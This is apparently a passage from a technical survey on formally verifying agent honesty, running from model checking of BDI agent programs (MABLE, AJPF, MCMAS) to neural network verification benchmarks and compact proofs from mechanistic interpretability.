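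In the worked example, the first of two agents starts with the beliefs a = 10, b = 2 and c = 5. It picks one and informs the second agent of it, and the model checker considers every choice. The property is that whenever the first agent is about to send "a = 10", it believes a = 10. To express "about to send", the compiler adds a marker to the program that is true only just before the send instruction. Spin confirmed the property. Wooldridge and colleagues then deleted the line that gives the agent its belief about a, but kept the line that sends the message, and the property failed.

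To get this failure, they also had to set the precondition for sending the message to "always true", which left only the agent's own program to keep it honest. MABLE lets developers define the precondition of each message type in a separate file. If that file contains the sincerity condition, an agent that tries to send something it doesn't believe has to wait until it believes it, possibly forever. Deleting the belief would then have left the agent stuck but not dishonest, and the property would still have held. A developer who does build the sincerity condition into the sending mechanism gets honesty without any proof about the rest of the program, but should check separately that the agent doesn't get stuck.

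The program never assigns a value to the variable a, so the agent's belief that a = 10 is only an entry in a set. This makes no difference to a check for honesty. The property also covers only one of the agent's three possible messages. The verifier would need to check two more such properties to show that the agent is honest whichever message it sends.

Wooldridge and colleagues give no running time for this example. For another program, of about 250 lines, in which a manager agent offers a task to two bidders, they report that checking each of two properties took about six minutes on a 500 MHz PC. Neither property was about honesty, but the times give some idea of how long such checks took on the hardware of the day.

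MABLE programs must have finitely many states and can't take outside input while they run, so a developer has to model the surroundings as another agent. Companies were also unlikely to deploy agents written in MABLE. Wooldridge and colleagues suggested generating Java code from verified MABLE programs, and said one could then claim "plausibly (if not entirely accurately)" that the Java system complied. Later tools check agents written in languages people already use. In *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, for example, Bordini, Fisher and colleagues translate AgentSpeak programs so that Spin and Java Pathfinder can check them.

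### The case for public commitments

All of this assumes that the verifier can read the agent's program. Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, argued in 1998 that a standard for communication between companies can't rely on that assumption and should define messages by their public consequences instead.

Vendors build their agents in different ways, and most practical agents have no explicit list of beliefs. A standard that attributed beliefs only to agents with such a list would exclude most of the agents it was meant for. Even two agents with identical lists can behave differently if the rest of their code differs, and it is then unclear whether they believe the same things. If an agent has no explicit list, its vendor can ascribe to it whatever beliefs make it compliant. Compliance then depends on the documentation, and a programmer could establish it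 by commenting in the code that the program is correct.

The standard also has to be useful when something goes wrong. If a sale between two agents fails, the parties need to find out which agent broke the rules, and they can't do this if the evidence is in code that a vendor keeps as a trade secret.

Singh also doubted that sincerity is the right requirement for commerce. Someone who bids at an auction owes the price even if they never intended to pay, because by convention a bid is a commitment. He proposed publishing protocols that assign commitments to roles. A seller might have to answer requests for prices, quote the same price to every buyer within a certain period, and honour a quote if the buyer accepts in time. The buyer has to make sure the payment goes through. Anyone with a record of the messages and payments can check whether the agents followed these rules without seeing either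 program.

This is a strong argument against FIPA's standard as it stood, and the difficulty persisted. Moreira, Wooldridge and Bordini (2011) still say it is extremely difficult to give such languages a satisfactory semantics.

### What the record of messages leaves out

Singh offers the rule about equal prices as a form of sincerity, but the rule only requires a seller's statements to be consistent with each other. A seller that believes its goods are broken can tell every buyer they are new, and quote them all the same price, without violating the rule.

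Adding a commitment to tell the truth would catch that seller, but it would still not test for honesty. Suppose the tank agent's owner has to pay for the consequences of any false message, and the sensor sticks at "full" while the tank is half empty. The honest version reports a full tank, so its owner pays. The faulty version is dishonest, but its owner owes nothing because its messages happen to be true. This may be enough for a factory that only needs correct messages, and judging statements by their truth is a reasonable standard in its own right. Singh accepted that a protocol that requires sincerity must also provide criteria for determining what an agent believes.

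An observer cannot determine an agent's beliefs from its messages alone. Suppose program A stores each sensor reading in its belief base and sends what it has stored, while program B stores the opposite of each reading and sends the opposite of what it has stored. If we take the belief bases at face value, A is always honest and B never is. But both programs send the same message for every reading, so an observer who sees only messages cannot tell them apart.

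An observer who reads B's code will see the two reversals, but they don't prove that B is dishonest. Perhaps its programmer used the label "full" for a tank that isn't full, in which case B is as honest as A. The observer needs a belief mapping to decide, and B's other behaviour can give a reason to choose one. If B stops the inflow when its base contains "full", the label means what it appears to mean, and B's messages contradict its beliefs. If B stops the inflow when its base contains "not full", the labels are probably swapped.

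An observer therefore needs both the program and a belief mapping. A vendor can protect its trade secrets by showing the code only to an auditor, who also needs evidence that the vendor is running the same code. The vendor and the auditor should agree on the mapping before the check begins. Otherwise the vendor can pick a mapping that makes its agent pass, which is the loophole Singh found in FIPA's standard.

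## How is honesty checked in a program that stores its beliefs?

To check honesty, a verifier takes an agent's program and an agreed belief mapping, then examines every possible run of the program. The tools in this section mostly work on BDI programs, because BDI languages already determine where an agent keeps its beliefs, goals and messages.

### How a BDI agent decides what to say

A BDI program runs in a loop. In each cycle, the agent reads its sensors and messages, updates its belief base, selects a plan and carries out the plan's next step. In a simple form of the update, the agent adds everything it now perceives and deletes any sensor-based belief that its sensors no longer report.

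A plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. The trigger is an event, such as taking on a new goal. The guard is a condition on the agent's own beliefs and goals, and the body lists the steps to carry out if the guard holds. In a simplified version of the language Gwendolen, the honest tank agent could have these plans:

```
+!report : { B full }                ← send(full)
+!report : { B not_full }            ← send(not_full)
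+!report : { ~B full, ~B not_full }  ← wait
```

Here `+!report` means that the agent takes on the goal of reporting, which it does in every cycle. `B` means "believes" and `~B` means "does not believe". The faulty version differs only in the first line, where the body is `send(not_full)`.

### Writing the property and searching the runs

*Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) describes AJPF, a model checker for programs like this one. AJPF is part of the MCAPL framework and extends Java Pathfinder. The agent's program runs in an interpreter written in Java, and AJPF explores every path the interpreter can take. Several languages, including Gwendolen and GOAL, have interpreters, so a verifier can use the same property language for agents written in any of them.

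That property language adds five operators to the usual "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇):

| Operator | When it holds for agent *a* and sentence or action *f* |
|---|---|
| B | *f* follows from *a*'s state by the inference procedure of *a*'s own language |
| G | *a* has the goal *f* |
| I | *a* has the goal *f* and has selected a plan for it |
| A | The last action that changed the environment was *a* doing *f* |
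| P | *f* is something perceptible that is true in the environment |

The definition of B gives the belief mapping. Under this definition, an agent believes the sentences in its belief base and whatever its own rules can derive from them, so the definition lies between the explicit and implicit readings of belief.

The language has no "for every S", so the verifier has to write out each sentence the agent can send. For the tank agent, honesty becomes

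□(A send(full) → B full) ∧ □(A send(not_full) → B not_full)

The verifier then replaces the real sensor with a program that supplies random readings. Whenever the agent requests a reading, AJPF saves the current state, follows one possible reading, and later returns to that state to follow the others. It stops following a path when it reaches a state it has already explored. AJPF also translates the negation of the property into a small automaton that checks each run for a violation, usually at the end of each reasoning cycle.

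The tank agent is small enough to search by hand. Its sensor can report "full", "not full" or nothing. After one cycle, the honest version has either sent "full" while believing it, sent "not full" while believing it, or waited with no belief. The next cycle leads back to the same three states, so there are no others to check. The formula holds in all three and in the starting state, where the agent hasn't done anything yet, so the honest version passes.

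For the faulty version, the search finds a violation in the first cycle:

| Step | Event | Belief base | Last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The agent takes on the goal of reporting | Empty | None |
| Perceive | The sensor reports "full" | Empty | None |
| Update | The agent adds "full" to its belief base | full | None |
| Select | The guard `B full` holds, so the agent selects the first plan | full | None |
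| Act | The agent sends "not full" | full | send(not_full) |
| Check | A send(not_full) is true and B not_full is false, so the property fails | full | send(not_full) |

A cautious verifier would also allow for a malfunctioning sensor that reports "full" and "not full" at once. The honest version still passes if it uses the first plan whose guard holds, because it then sends "full" and its belief base contains "full".

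### When the agent has to believe what it says

The check depends on the third plan, which tells the agent to wait. The operator A refers to the agent's last action, however long ago the agent performed it. Suppose the honest version has no third plan and sends "full". In the next cycle the sensor reports nothing, so the agent deletes its belief and does nothing. Its last action is still sending "full", but it no longer believes "full", so AJPF would report a violation even though the agent was honest when it sent the message. The third plan prevents this false alarm if the environment records waiting as an action.

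Timing can also make an agent really dishonest. Suppose the agent has to connect to the control room before it can send anything:

```
+!report : { B full }  ← connect; send(full)
```

The agent checks the guard when it selects the plan, but it sends the message a cycle later. If the sensor switches to "not full" while the agent is connecting, the agent updates its belief base and then sends "full" anyway. AJPF's search would find such a run. The toolkit behind AJPF supports languages in which each step of a plan can have a guard, so the programmer can fix this by requiring `B full` again just before the agent sends the message.

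### The search-and-rescue robots

In 2013, Dennis and colleagues applied the model checker AJPF to a simplified rescue scenario in which a robot searches a three-by-three grid for a person buried under rubble. The robot keeps moving to squares it hasn't checked until it believes either that it has found someone or that the whole area is empty. Whenever the robot asked for its perceptions, AJPF checked both the case where the robot saw a human and the case where it didn't.

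AJPF proved that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty. It also proved that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it will eventually believe it has been in each of the nine squares. These results don't depend on accurate sensors, but they also don't show that the robot will find a real person.

For that, the researchers added three assumptions:

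- The robot believes it sees a human exactly when they are in the same square.
- The robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
- The human stays in one square.

They then combined these assumptions with the second result. Suppose the human is in the top-left square and the robot never believes it sees anyone. The AJPF result implies that the robot will at some point believe it is in the top-left square. Since its movement is accurate, it will actually be there, and since its sensor is accurate, it will believe it sees the human. This contradicts the supposition, so the robot must find the human eventually. An automatic theorem prover, the Logics Workbench, confirmed the argument for the whole grid. If the human can move, the argument fails because the two might keep missing each other.

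A second robot lifts the rubble. AJPF checked each robot separately, which keeps its searches small. It proved that if the searcher believes it has found someone, it eventually sends the lifter a message, and that if the lifter receives such a message, it eventually believes the person is free. If every message arrives, it follows that whenever the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter will eventually believe that person is free.

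In another version, the lifter keeps removing rubble until its sensors report that the area is clear. The researchers could not prove that this lifter would ever believe the human was free, because the sensors might never report a clear area. But they could prove that once the lifter believes a human is at some position, it eventually either intends to free the human or believes the human is free.

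The property checked for the searcher's messages is a form of disclosure, and a searcher that reported a human in every square it visited would also satisfy it. Honesty would require the searcher to report a human only where it believes there is one, and Dennis and colleagues do not report checking this. It would be worth checking because the lifter adds every report from the searcher to its own belief base.

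### Honesty in a satellite formation

They did check honesty for one message in another example, a group of satellites that fly in formation. A leader assigns each satellite a position, and each follower tells the leader when it is maintaining that position. AJPF proved that a follower sends this message only if it believes that its position is the middle one and that it is maintaining that position.

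The rescue results come without state counts or running times, but Dennis and colleagues give both for the satellites, on a laptop with a 2.8 GHz dual-core processor:

| What AJPF proved | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| With no failures, a satellite eventually believes it is maintaining its position | 33 | 10 s |
| A follower says it is maintaining its position only if it believes so | 472 | 3 min 15 s |
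| If the leader believes the satellites are in a square, it will later believe they are in a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |
| If thrusters can fail, a satellite eventually believes it is maintaining its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

All the results except the one about honesty also assume that other parts of the system work, for example that the satellite receives a flight plan when it requests one.

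Researchers have verified honesty itself in a BDI program, but only for one message, as in the earlier MABLE check. The satellite check considered only the middle position in a line. A follower can also report that it has aborted a manoeuvre because of a thruster failure, but the researchers left thruster failures out of this check. To prove that the follower is honest in general, they would have to add a condition for that message and cover every position.

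The check also requires deciding which beliefs the message expresses. The message says only that a particular satellite is maintaining its position, while the belief base has separate entries for which position that is and whether the satellite is maintaining it. The satellite adds the second entry after it comes close to its position and issues the command to stay there. The proof therefore shows that the message matches the agent's record of what it has done, but not that the satellite is in position, which depends on its sensors and controls.

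The developers wrote the satellite code without verification in mind and had tested it in simulation and on laboratory hardware. Model checking still led them to add plans for cases that testing had missed. In one of these, information about a broken thruster arrived after the satellite had aborted its manoeuvre.

### What limits AJPF

AJPF's searches take a long time even when there are few states. In the 2011 paper, Dennis and colleagues checked a property of two robots that collect and burn rubbish, and AJPF took nine hours to search 23,655 states. The model checker Spin took 65 seconds to search 333,413 states in an earlier translation of the same example. AJPF is slower because every step of the agent involves many low-level Java instructions. The number of states also grew exponentially as the researchers added agents to their examples.

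The number of possible perceptions causes a similar problem. If an agent has 20 independent sensors that each report yes or no, it can receive more than a million combinations of readings in each cycle. Dennis and colleagues dealt with this by restricting what the satellites could perceive. They list the permitted inputs next to each result, and each proof covers only those inputs.

A BDI agent's vocabulary also has to be small, because the verifier must write a condition for every message. This is practical for satellites that report a few positions, but not for an agent that can compose new sentences. The BDI agent's plans are written by hand as well, and if it learned a new plan after the check, the proof would no longer apply.

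A verifier who uses AJPF's version of GOAL also has to assume that its interpreter runs programs as the definition of GOAL requires. Dennis and colleagues thought they could prove this but had not done so.

### Proof assistants

Theorem proving avoids these long searches. It usually relies on a proof assistant, which checks each step of a proof and can fill in some steps automatically. In the early 2020s, Alexander Birch Jensen and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to formalise a framework for verifying GOAL programs.

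GOAL suits this approach because its definition is short. An agent's state consists of a set of beliefs and a set of goals. The agent believes whatever follows logically from its set of beliefs, so GOAL uses the implicit reading of belief. Each rule in the program specifies an action to perform if a condition on this state holds.

Suppose a GOAL version of the tank agent has a single rule, which lets it send S if it believes S. The agent is honest at the start because it has not said anything, and it stays honest because it can send S only when it believes S. This argument covers every S at once.

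To prove the faulty version honest, we would have to show that an agent that believes "full" also believes "not full". This is impossible unless the agent's beliefs contradict each other, in which case every sentence follows from them. The proof assistant would leave this step unproved. The programmer could then see which rule is at fault, but a proof assistant, unlike a model checker, does not automatically provide a run in which the agent misreports.

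The main drawback of proofs about larger agents is the human effort they require. Someone has to find statements that remain true throughout every run and are strong enough to imply the property, whereas someone using a model checker only has to supply the program and the property.

### Programs that store probabilities

The agents described so far store their beliefs as sentences. Belief programs store probabilities instead and can use them in their instructions. For example, an agent could keep checking a sensor until it is at least 90% sure that the tank is full. Belief programs extend Golog, a language for controlling robots, and allow for sensors and movements that are not fully reliable.

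*On the Verification of Belief Programs* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2022) gives the example of a robot searching for coffee, which is at position 2 on a line. The robot believes it is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, but it is actually at 0 or further left. When it tries to move one unit to the right, it succeeds half the time and otherwise stays where it is. Its sensor detects the coffee 80% of the time at position 2 and gives a false positive 10% of the time at positions 1 and 3, but the robot believes the sensor is perfect.

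One property to check is whether the robot has at least a 5% chance of becoming certain, within two steps, that it has reached the coffee. Suppose it starts at position 0. After it tries to move, it gives probability 1/4 to position 0, 1/2 to position 1 and 1/4 to position 2. It then uses its sensor, and if the sensor reports coffee, the robot becomes certain that it is at position 2, because it thinks the sensor cannot be wrong.

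But the robot can't have reached position 2 in one move. It has a 50% chance of being at position 1, where the sensor has a 10% chance of a false positive, so its chance of becoming certain is 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%. Whenever this happens, the robot is wrong. If it then announced that it had found the coffee, it would be honest, and its stated confidence would match its stored probability, but the announcement would be false. If it starts further to the left, it has no chance of becoming certain in two steps, so the property does not hold for every starting position.

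Liu and Lakemeyer prove that no algorithm can verify every property of every belief program, even if the effect of each action does not depend on the current situation. Their proof uses probabilistic automata, machines that read a string of letters and move at random between finitely many states, with probabilities that depend on the letter and the current state. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether some string gives it at least a certain probability of ending in an accepting state. Liu and Lakemeyer turn the machine into a belief program in which each action corresponds to a letter, and the agent's confidence that it is in an accepting state equals the machine's probability of being in one. An algorithm that could decide whether the agent ever becomes confident enough could therefore also decide the question about automata, which is impossible.

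The problem remains undecidable when the probability of each outcome is fixed, a restriction that rules out useful sensors, if the effects of actions can still depend on the situation. Liu and Lakemeyer leave open whether it becomes decidable when the probabilities are fixed and the effects do not depend on the situation.

They also prove that verification is decidable for properties with a limit on the number of steps, such as the coffee robot's two. The robot has infinitely many possible starting positions, but only three groups of them need separate checks: 0, −1, and everything further left. The verifier can build one finite model for each group and give it to an existing probabilistic model checker.

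A year later, in *Verifying Belief-Based Programs via Symbolic Dynamic Programming*, Liu, Huang and colleagues proposed an algorithm for properties without such a limit. The algorithm repeatedly calculates the highest probability of the agent reaching a given belief, using formulas to handle many situations at once. In their version of the example, the robot believes it is at 0, its sensor really is perfect, and each move takes it one unit with probability 0.8 or two units with probability 0.2. They ask whether the robot has at most a 10% chance of ever becoming certain that it is at the coffee.

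We can answer this by hand. If the robot really starts at 0 and uses its sensor after every move, it has a 0.2 chance of landing on 2 immediately. It has a 0.8 chance of landing on 1, and from there a 0.8 chance of landing on 2 with its next move. The total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84, so the answer is no. The algorithm can automate calculations like this one, but it can't settle every case because the general problem is undecidable.

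Honesty is often easier to verify than these properties. Suppose a belief program lets the tank agent say "full" only immediately after testing that its probability for "full" is at least 0.9. We can then tell from the program's text that the agent never says "full" with less confidence. It is much harder to determine whether the agent will ever become confident enough to say so.

### Knowledge without stored beliefs

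MCMAS, a model checker developed by Alessio Lomuscio and colleagues, instead checks what an agent knows in Wooldridge's sense, meaning what is true in every reachable state that the agent cannot tell apart from the current one.

If the tank agent's sensor can err, requiring the agent to know what it says would be too strict, as with Wooldridge's version of the sincerity condition. The verifier can instead make the belief base an ordinary variable in the model and check honesty by testing whether the message matches it.

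The knowledge operator is useful for describing the listener. Suppose the control-room operator sees the agent's current message but not its belief base. We could require that whenever the agent sends "full", the operator knows that the agent believes "full":

□(message = full → K_operator(belief = full))

This is equivalent to honesty for that message. If the agent is honest, it believes "full" in every reachable state in which it sends "full". Those are exactly the states the operator can't rule out, so the operator knows that the agent believes "full". Conversely, if the operator knows that the agent believes "full", the agent does believe it. The faulty version sends "not full" whichever belief it has, so the operator can't learn its belief from the message. AJPF cannot express this property directly, because its property language does not allow statements about what one agent knows or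 believes about another's beliefs.

The operator's knowledge, however, depends on the model. The definition assumes that the operator knows which states the program can reach, but a real operator may not know how the program works. If the verifier leaves out a state in which the agent lies, the operator in the model will know something that a real operator could not.

MCMAS represents large sets of states compactly instead of storing each state separately. But the person checking an agent normally has to write a model of it in MCMAS's own language, and the result applies to the real program only if the model is accurate. Dennis and colleagues investigated using AJPF to generate models from agent programs and export them to other checkers, including MCMAS. Nobody would then have to write the model by hand, though it would still need a finite number of states.

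## What can be proved about neural networks and the agents they control?

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers it computes along the way, called activations, are unlabelled, so no part of the network is marked as holding beliefs, as it would be in a BDI program. Researchers can still prove properties of neural networks, but those properties are also about numbers.

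Suppose a small network takes over part of the tank agent's job. It receives two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and computes a number y that sets the speed of the inflow pump. The pipe can withstand a pump speed of up to 1.2, so the verifier has to prove that y ≤ 1.2 for every pair of readings. Most work on neural network verification is likewise about whether a network's output stays within certain bounds for all inputs in a region.

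### Bounds for a network with two neurons

Let the network compute

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each ReLU is one neuron, which is on when its output is positive and off when its output is 0.

We can't test infinitely many pairs of readings, but we can compute bounds that hold for all of them. The method that takes the least computation, interval bound propagation, works out the smallest and largest possible value at each stage and passes only those two numbers to the next. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1 lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. These bounds on y are correct, but they don't show that the pipe is safe.

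In fact, y never exceeds 1. The first neuron outputs 1 only if x₂ = 0, and the second only if x₂ = 1. The intervals don't record that both neurons use the same x₂, so they allow for a combination that can't occur. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), such methods can be badly wrong about what a network can do, though they work well in practice.

We can get a better bound by using straight lines. If z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives

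y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 = x₁ + 1/2

Now x₂ cancels out, and the bound falls to 1.5. That is still more than 1.2, so the verifier has to split the problem into cases.

One option is to split the inputs. If x₂ lies in a slice of width w, interval bounds give y ≤ 1 + w, so five slices of width 0.2 are enough to prove that the pipe is safe. No finite number of slices would prove y ≤ 1, however. Splitting on whether each neuron is on or off does this with three cases:

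| First neuron | Second neuron | y | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | On or off | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 1 |
| On | Off | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| On | On | (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 2x₁ − 1 | 1 |

The best verifiers automate this process, known as branch and bound. They compute a bound, stop if it proves the property, and otherwise split on a neuron or an input and repeat the calculation for each part. They also search for counterexamples. If the pipe could withstand speeds only up to 0.9, trying x₁ = 1 would refute the property immediately.

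### Why no method is fast for every network

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a verifier called Reluplex and proved that deciding whether a property of a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network once, but every known method for deciding whether one exists can take exponential time, as with detecting hidden contradictions in a belief base.

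The difficulty arises because ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. Let the inputs a, b and c be 0 for false and 1 for true. Then ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if the condition "a or b or not c" fails, and 0 if it holds. A network can add up the outputs of one such neuron for each condition in a long list. To rule out inputs strictly between 0 and 1, it can also add up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs x, which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. Some input makes both sums 0 exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies every condition. Deciding whether such a choice exists is a standard NP-complete problem.

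A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off. A verifier rarely has to consider them all, because many neurons are always on or always off within a small input region. The theorem implies that, unless P = NP, every exact verifier will be slow on some networks, though it doesn't imply that any particular network is hard to verify.

### The scale of current verifiers

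Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. In 2025, 8 teams took part, and the main track had 16 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, there were 11 teams and 24 benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2026 main track had 3,373 tasks, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to about 138 million.

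The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with case splitting, as in the pump example. It settled 3,164 tasks, or 94%, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Property | Time limit per task | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft meets safety rules | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
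| safeNLP | 4,000 | All points in a box of sentence encodings get the same label | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | An image keeps its label when selected pixels change | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | An image keeps its label under small changes | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | An image keeps its label when every pixel changes by up to 1/255 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |

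Verifiers have become much faster. When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu networks, a single property could take days, and some checks never finished. Three tools now settle all 186 tasks within the time limit.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers are roughly 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet16, but α,β-CROWN settled a much smaller share of their tasks, partly because of how contributors chose the tasks. Some VGGNet16 properties allow only one pixel to change, and the transformer benchmark leaves out images that a simple method can already verify.

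Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this doesn't remove the problem. One such network classifies 83.5% of a standard set of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN also proved that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel would make the classification wrong. For another 6.6%, it found neither a proof nor a counterexample within 1,000 seconds.

Verifiers have bugs too. One tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. There is good reason to doubt the perfect score of another tool, ACT, which reported proving all 200 vision-transformer properties. No other tool proved more than 123, and false proofs are hard to detect on that benchmark because its designers had removed most images with known counterexamples. ACT also gave 10 incorrect answers elsewhere and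 settled only about a quarter of the CIFAR-100 tasks.

One benchmark for catching such errors consists of 100 networks that encode logic puzzles with known answers. In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Even then, a proof might not hold for the network as it runs on a computer, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computers round.

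### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, which are harder to bound than ReLU networks because attention multiplies activations by each other and not only by fixed weights. Treating the factors in such a product separately can give too wide a range. If z lies between −1 and 1, this method gives a range of −1 to 1 for z × z, but the true range is 0 to 1. The transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with a simpler one.

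It is also hard to say which inputs a proof about text should cover. A small change to an image is a small change to its pixel values, but no similar range of numbers contains all the ways to rephrase a sentence. The safeNLP benchmark is an attempt to construct one. One of its two networks detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, which a chatbot has to recognise before it can give an honest answer. The researchers generated variants of each question with the same meaning and used a language model to help convert each variant into 30 numbers. The verifier then has to prove that the network recognises the question at every point in the smallest box that contains all the variants.

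The two best tools settled every task in this benchmark, and found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080. But a counterexample is a point in the box and may not correspond to any sentence. A paraphrase that the researchers didn't generate could also lie outside the box. The proofs cover only the small classifier, not the language model that encodes the sentences or the chatbot's answers.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) checks the generated text instead. Starting from a prompt, the method follows only the most likely next words for a limited number of steps, then runs a probabilistic model checker on the resulting tree. If it follows three words at each of ten steps, the tree has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 endings. The results hold only for that prompt and those continuations. Someone also has to supply a way to score the texts, so a proof that an answer is true depends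 on an outside judgement of truth.

A zero-knowledge proof can also show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes zkGPT, which can produce such a proof in under 25 seconds for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, though not yet for long texts. A vendor could use one to convince an auditor that it is running the approved model, but the proof would not show whether the model's answer was honest.

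### Agents that act and remember

An agent runs its network again and again, and each action affects what it observes next. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) verify this whole loop. At each step, the agent uses its observation and its memory, a list of numbers carried over from the previous step, to choose an action and update the memory. The environment may respond in several ways, and the proof has to cover them all. The specifications combine operators such as "always" and "eventually" with linear inequalities about the environment, for example that a pole's angle always stays below a certain limit.

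Their method first propagates bounds from one step to the next. They illustrate this with a network that receives two new inputs between 0 and 1 at each step and keeps one number, z, in memory. It starts with z = 0 and computes

new z = ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + z)

Interval bounds allow the first inner neuron to output 1 while the second outputs 0, so the upper bound on z rises by 1 at every step. In reality, the second inner neuron's output is always at least as large as the first's, so z stays at 0 and the error in the bound grows without limit.

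If the bounds are too loose, the method translates several steps of the loop into a mixed-integer linear program. This is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, here 0 for a neuron that is off and 1 for a neuron that is on. A standard solver can then find the exact answer. The bounds can still reduce the number of cases the solver must consider by showing that a neuron is always on or always off. In the example, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the verifier can replace ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with x₁ + x₂.

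Hosseini and colleagues prove that an algorithm can decide every property that covers a fixed number of steps, but that no algorithm can decide all properties without such a limit. To prove that a property always holds, their method searches for a set of states that includes every starting state, that the system can never leave, and in which the property holds. To refute a claim that an event eventually happens, it searches for a loop in which the event never happens, as a model checker does for disclosure.

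In one experiment, the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The researchers tested four limits on the pole's angle, from 4.5° to 18°, and required the cart to stay near the centre. An agent with two memory layers of 16 neurons passed all four checks, so it keeps the pole balanced indefinitely. Each check took under 12 seconds. An agent with a single layer of 16 failed all four. For an agent with a single layer of 32, two checks reached the time limit of 10,000 seconds.

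Another experiment compared the new method with two earlier ones on a simulated moon lander controlled by a network with two memory layers of 32 neurons. The table gives the time needed to check whether the lander's tilt is below 6° at a given step.

| Step | 2019 method | 2023 method | 2025 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 s | 12.5 s | 0.1 s |
| 5 | 8,649 s | 78 s | 50 s |
| 10 | Over 10,000 s | 1,392 s | 396 s |

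Hosseini and colleagues say their method is about ten times faster than the 2023 one at larger numbers of steps, but at ten steps it is only about four times faster. The standard version of this simulator runs at 50 steps per second, so ten steps are a fifth of a second of flight. In a third experiment, with two or four agents moving towards landmarks, the running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

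The equations for the cart and the lander contain sines and cosines, which the method can't handle directly. The researchers replaced these functions with approximations made of straight pieces, so the guarantees apply to the approximate physics.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

The methods described so far treat the weights as arbitrary numbers. But in the pump example, noticing that x₂ cancels when both neurons are on gives a short proof that y is at most 1 in that case. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for this kind of insight by working out what algorithm a trained network has learned. Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* to prove how accurate small transformers are.

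The main task was to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs, so a computer can try them all and calculate the exact accuracy. This counts as a proof, but a very long one, and with 20 numbers there would be more than 10³⁶ inputs.

The transformers solve the task by paying more attention to larger numbers and copying the number that gets the most attention. A proof can use this to avoid checking every input. It groups inputs, for instance by their largest number, and works out the worst case for each group. If the network gives the right answer in the worst case, it is right for the whole group. If not, the proof counts every input in the group as an error, even those the network gets right, so the accuracy it establishes is a guaranteed minimum.

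Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the computation needed to check it. They tried 102 proof strategies on 151 transformers. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, because they grouped more inputs together or replaced the weights with simpler approximations. But proofs based on a more accurate account of how the network works gave better guarantees, so understanding the network can partly make up for what a shorter proof loses.

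The main obstacle was the part of the weights that no explanation covers. Suppose the explanation leaves 32 errors of up to 0.1 each. If their signs are random, they usually cancel enough to total less than 1. A short proof that uses no other information about them has to allow for a total of 3.2, which may be enough to change the answer. In a network with many layers, these allowances compound.

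Later work extended the approach to other small networks. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wilson Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into a single rearrangement. For 45% of the networks they trained, Wu and colleagues could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% in about a third of the time needed to try every input. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Chun Hei Yip and colleagues, 2024) showed how to bound the ReLU layer of a clock-arithmetic network without treating each neuron separately. Each of these networks performs one mathematical task on a small set of inputs.

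### What a specification of honesty would need

Some of these results come close to truthfulness. If a network's output counts as the statement "the largest number is 61", its accuracy is the share of its statements that are true, and a guarantee of 100% would prove it truthful. The same works for the tank if the model includes the tank's actual level, L, and "full" means at least 95% full. The specification is then

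□(message = full → L ≥ 0.95)

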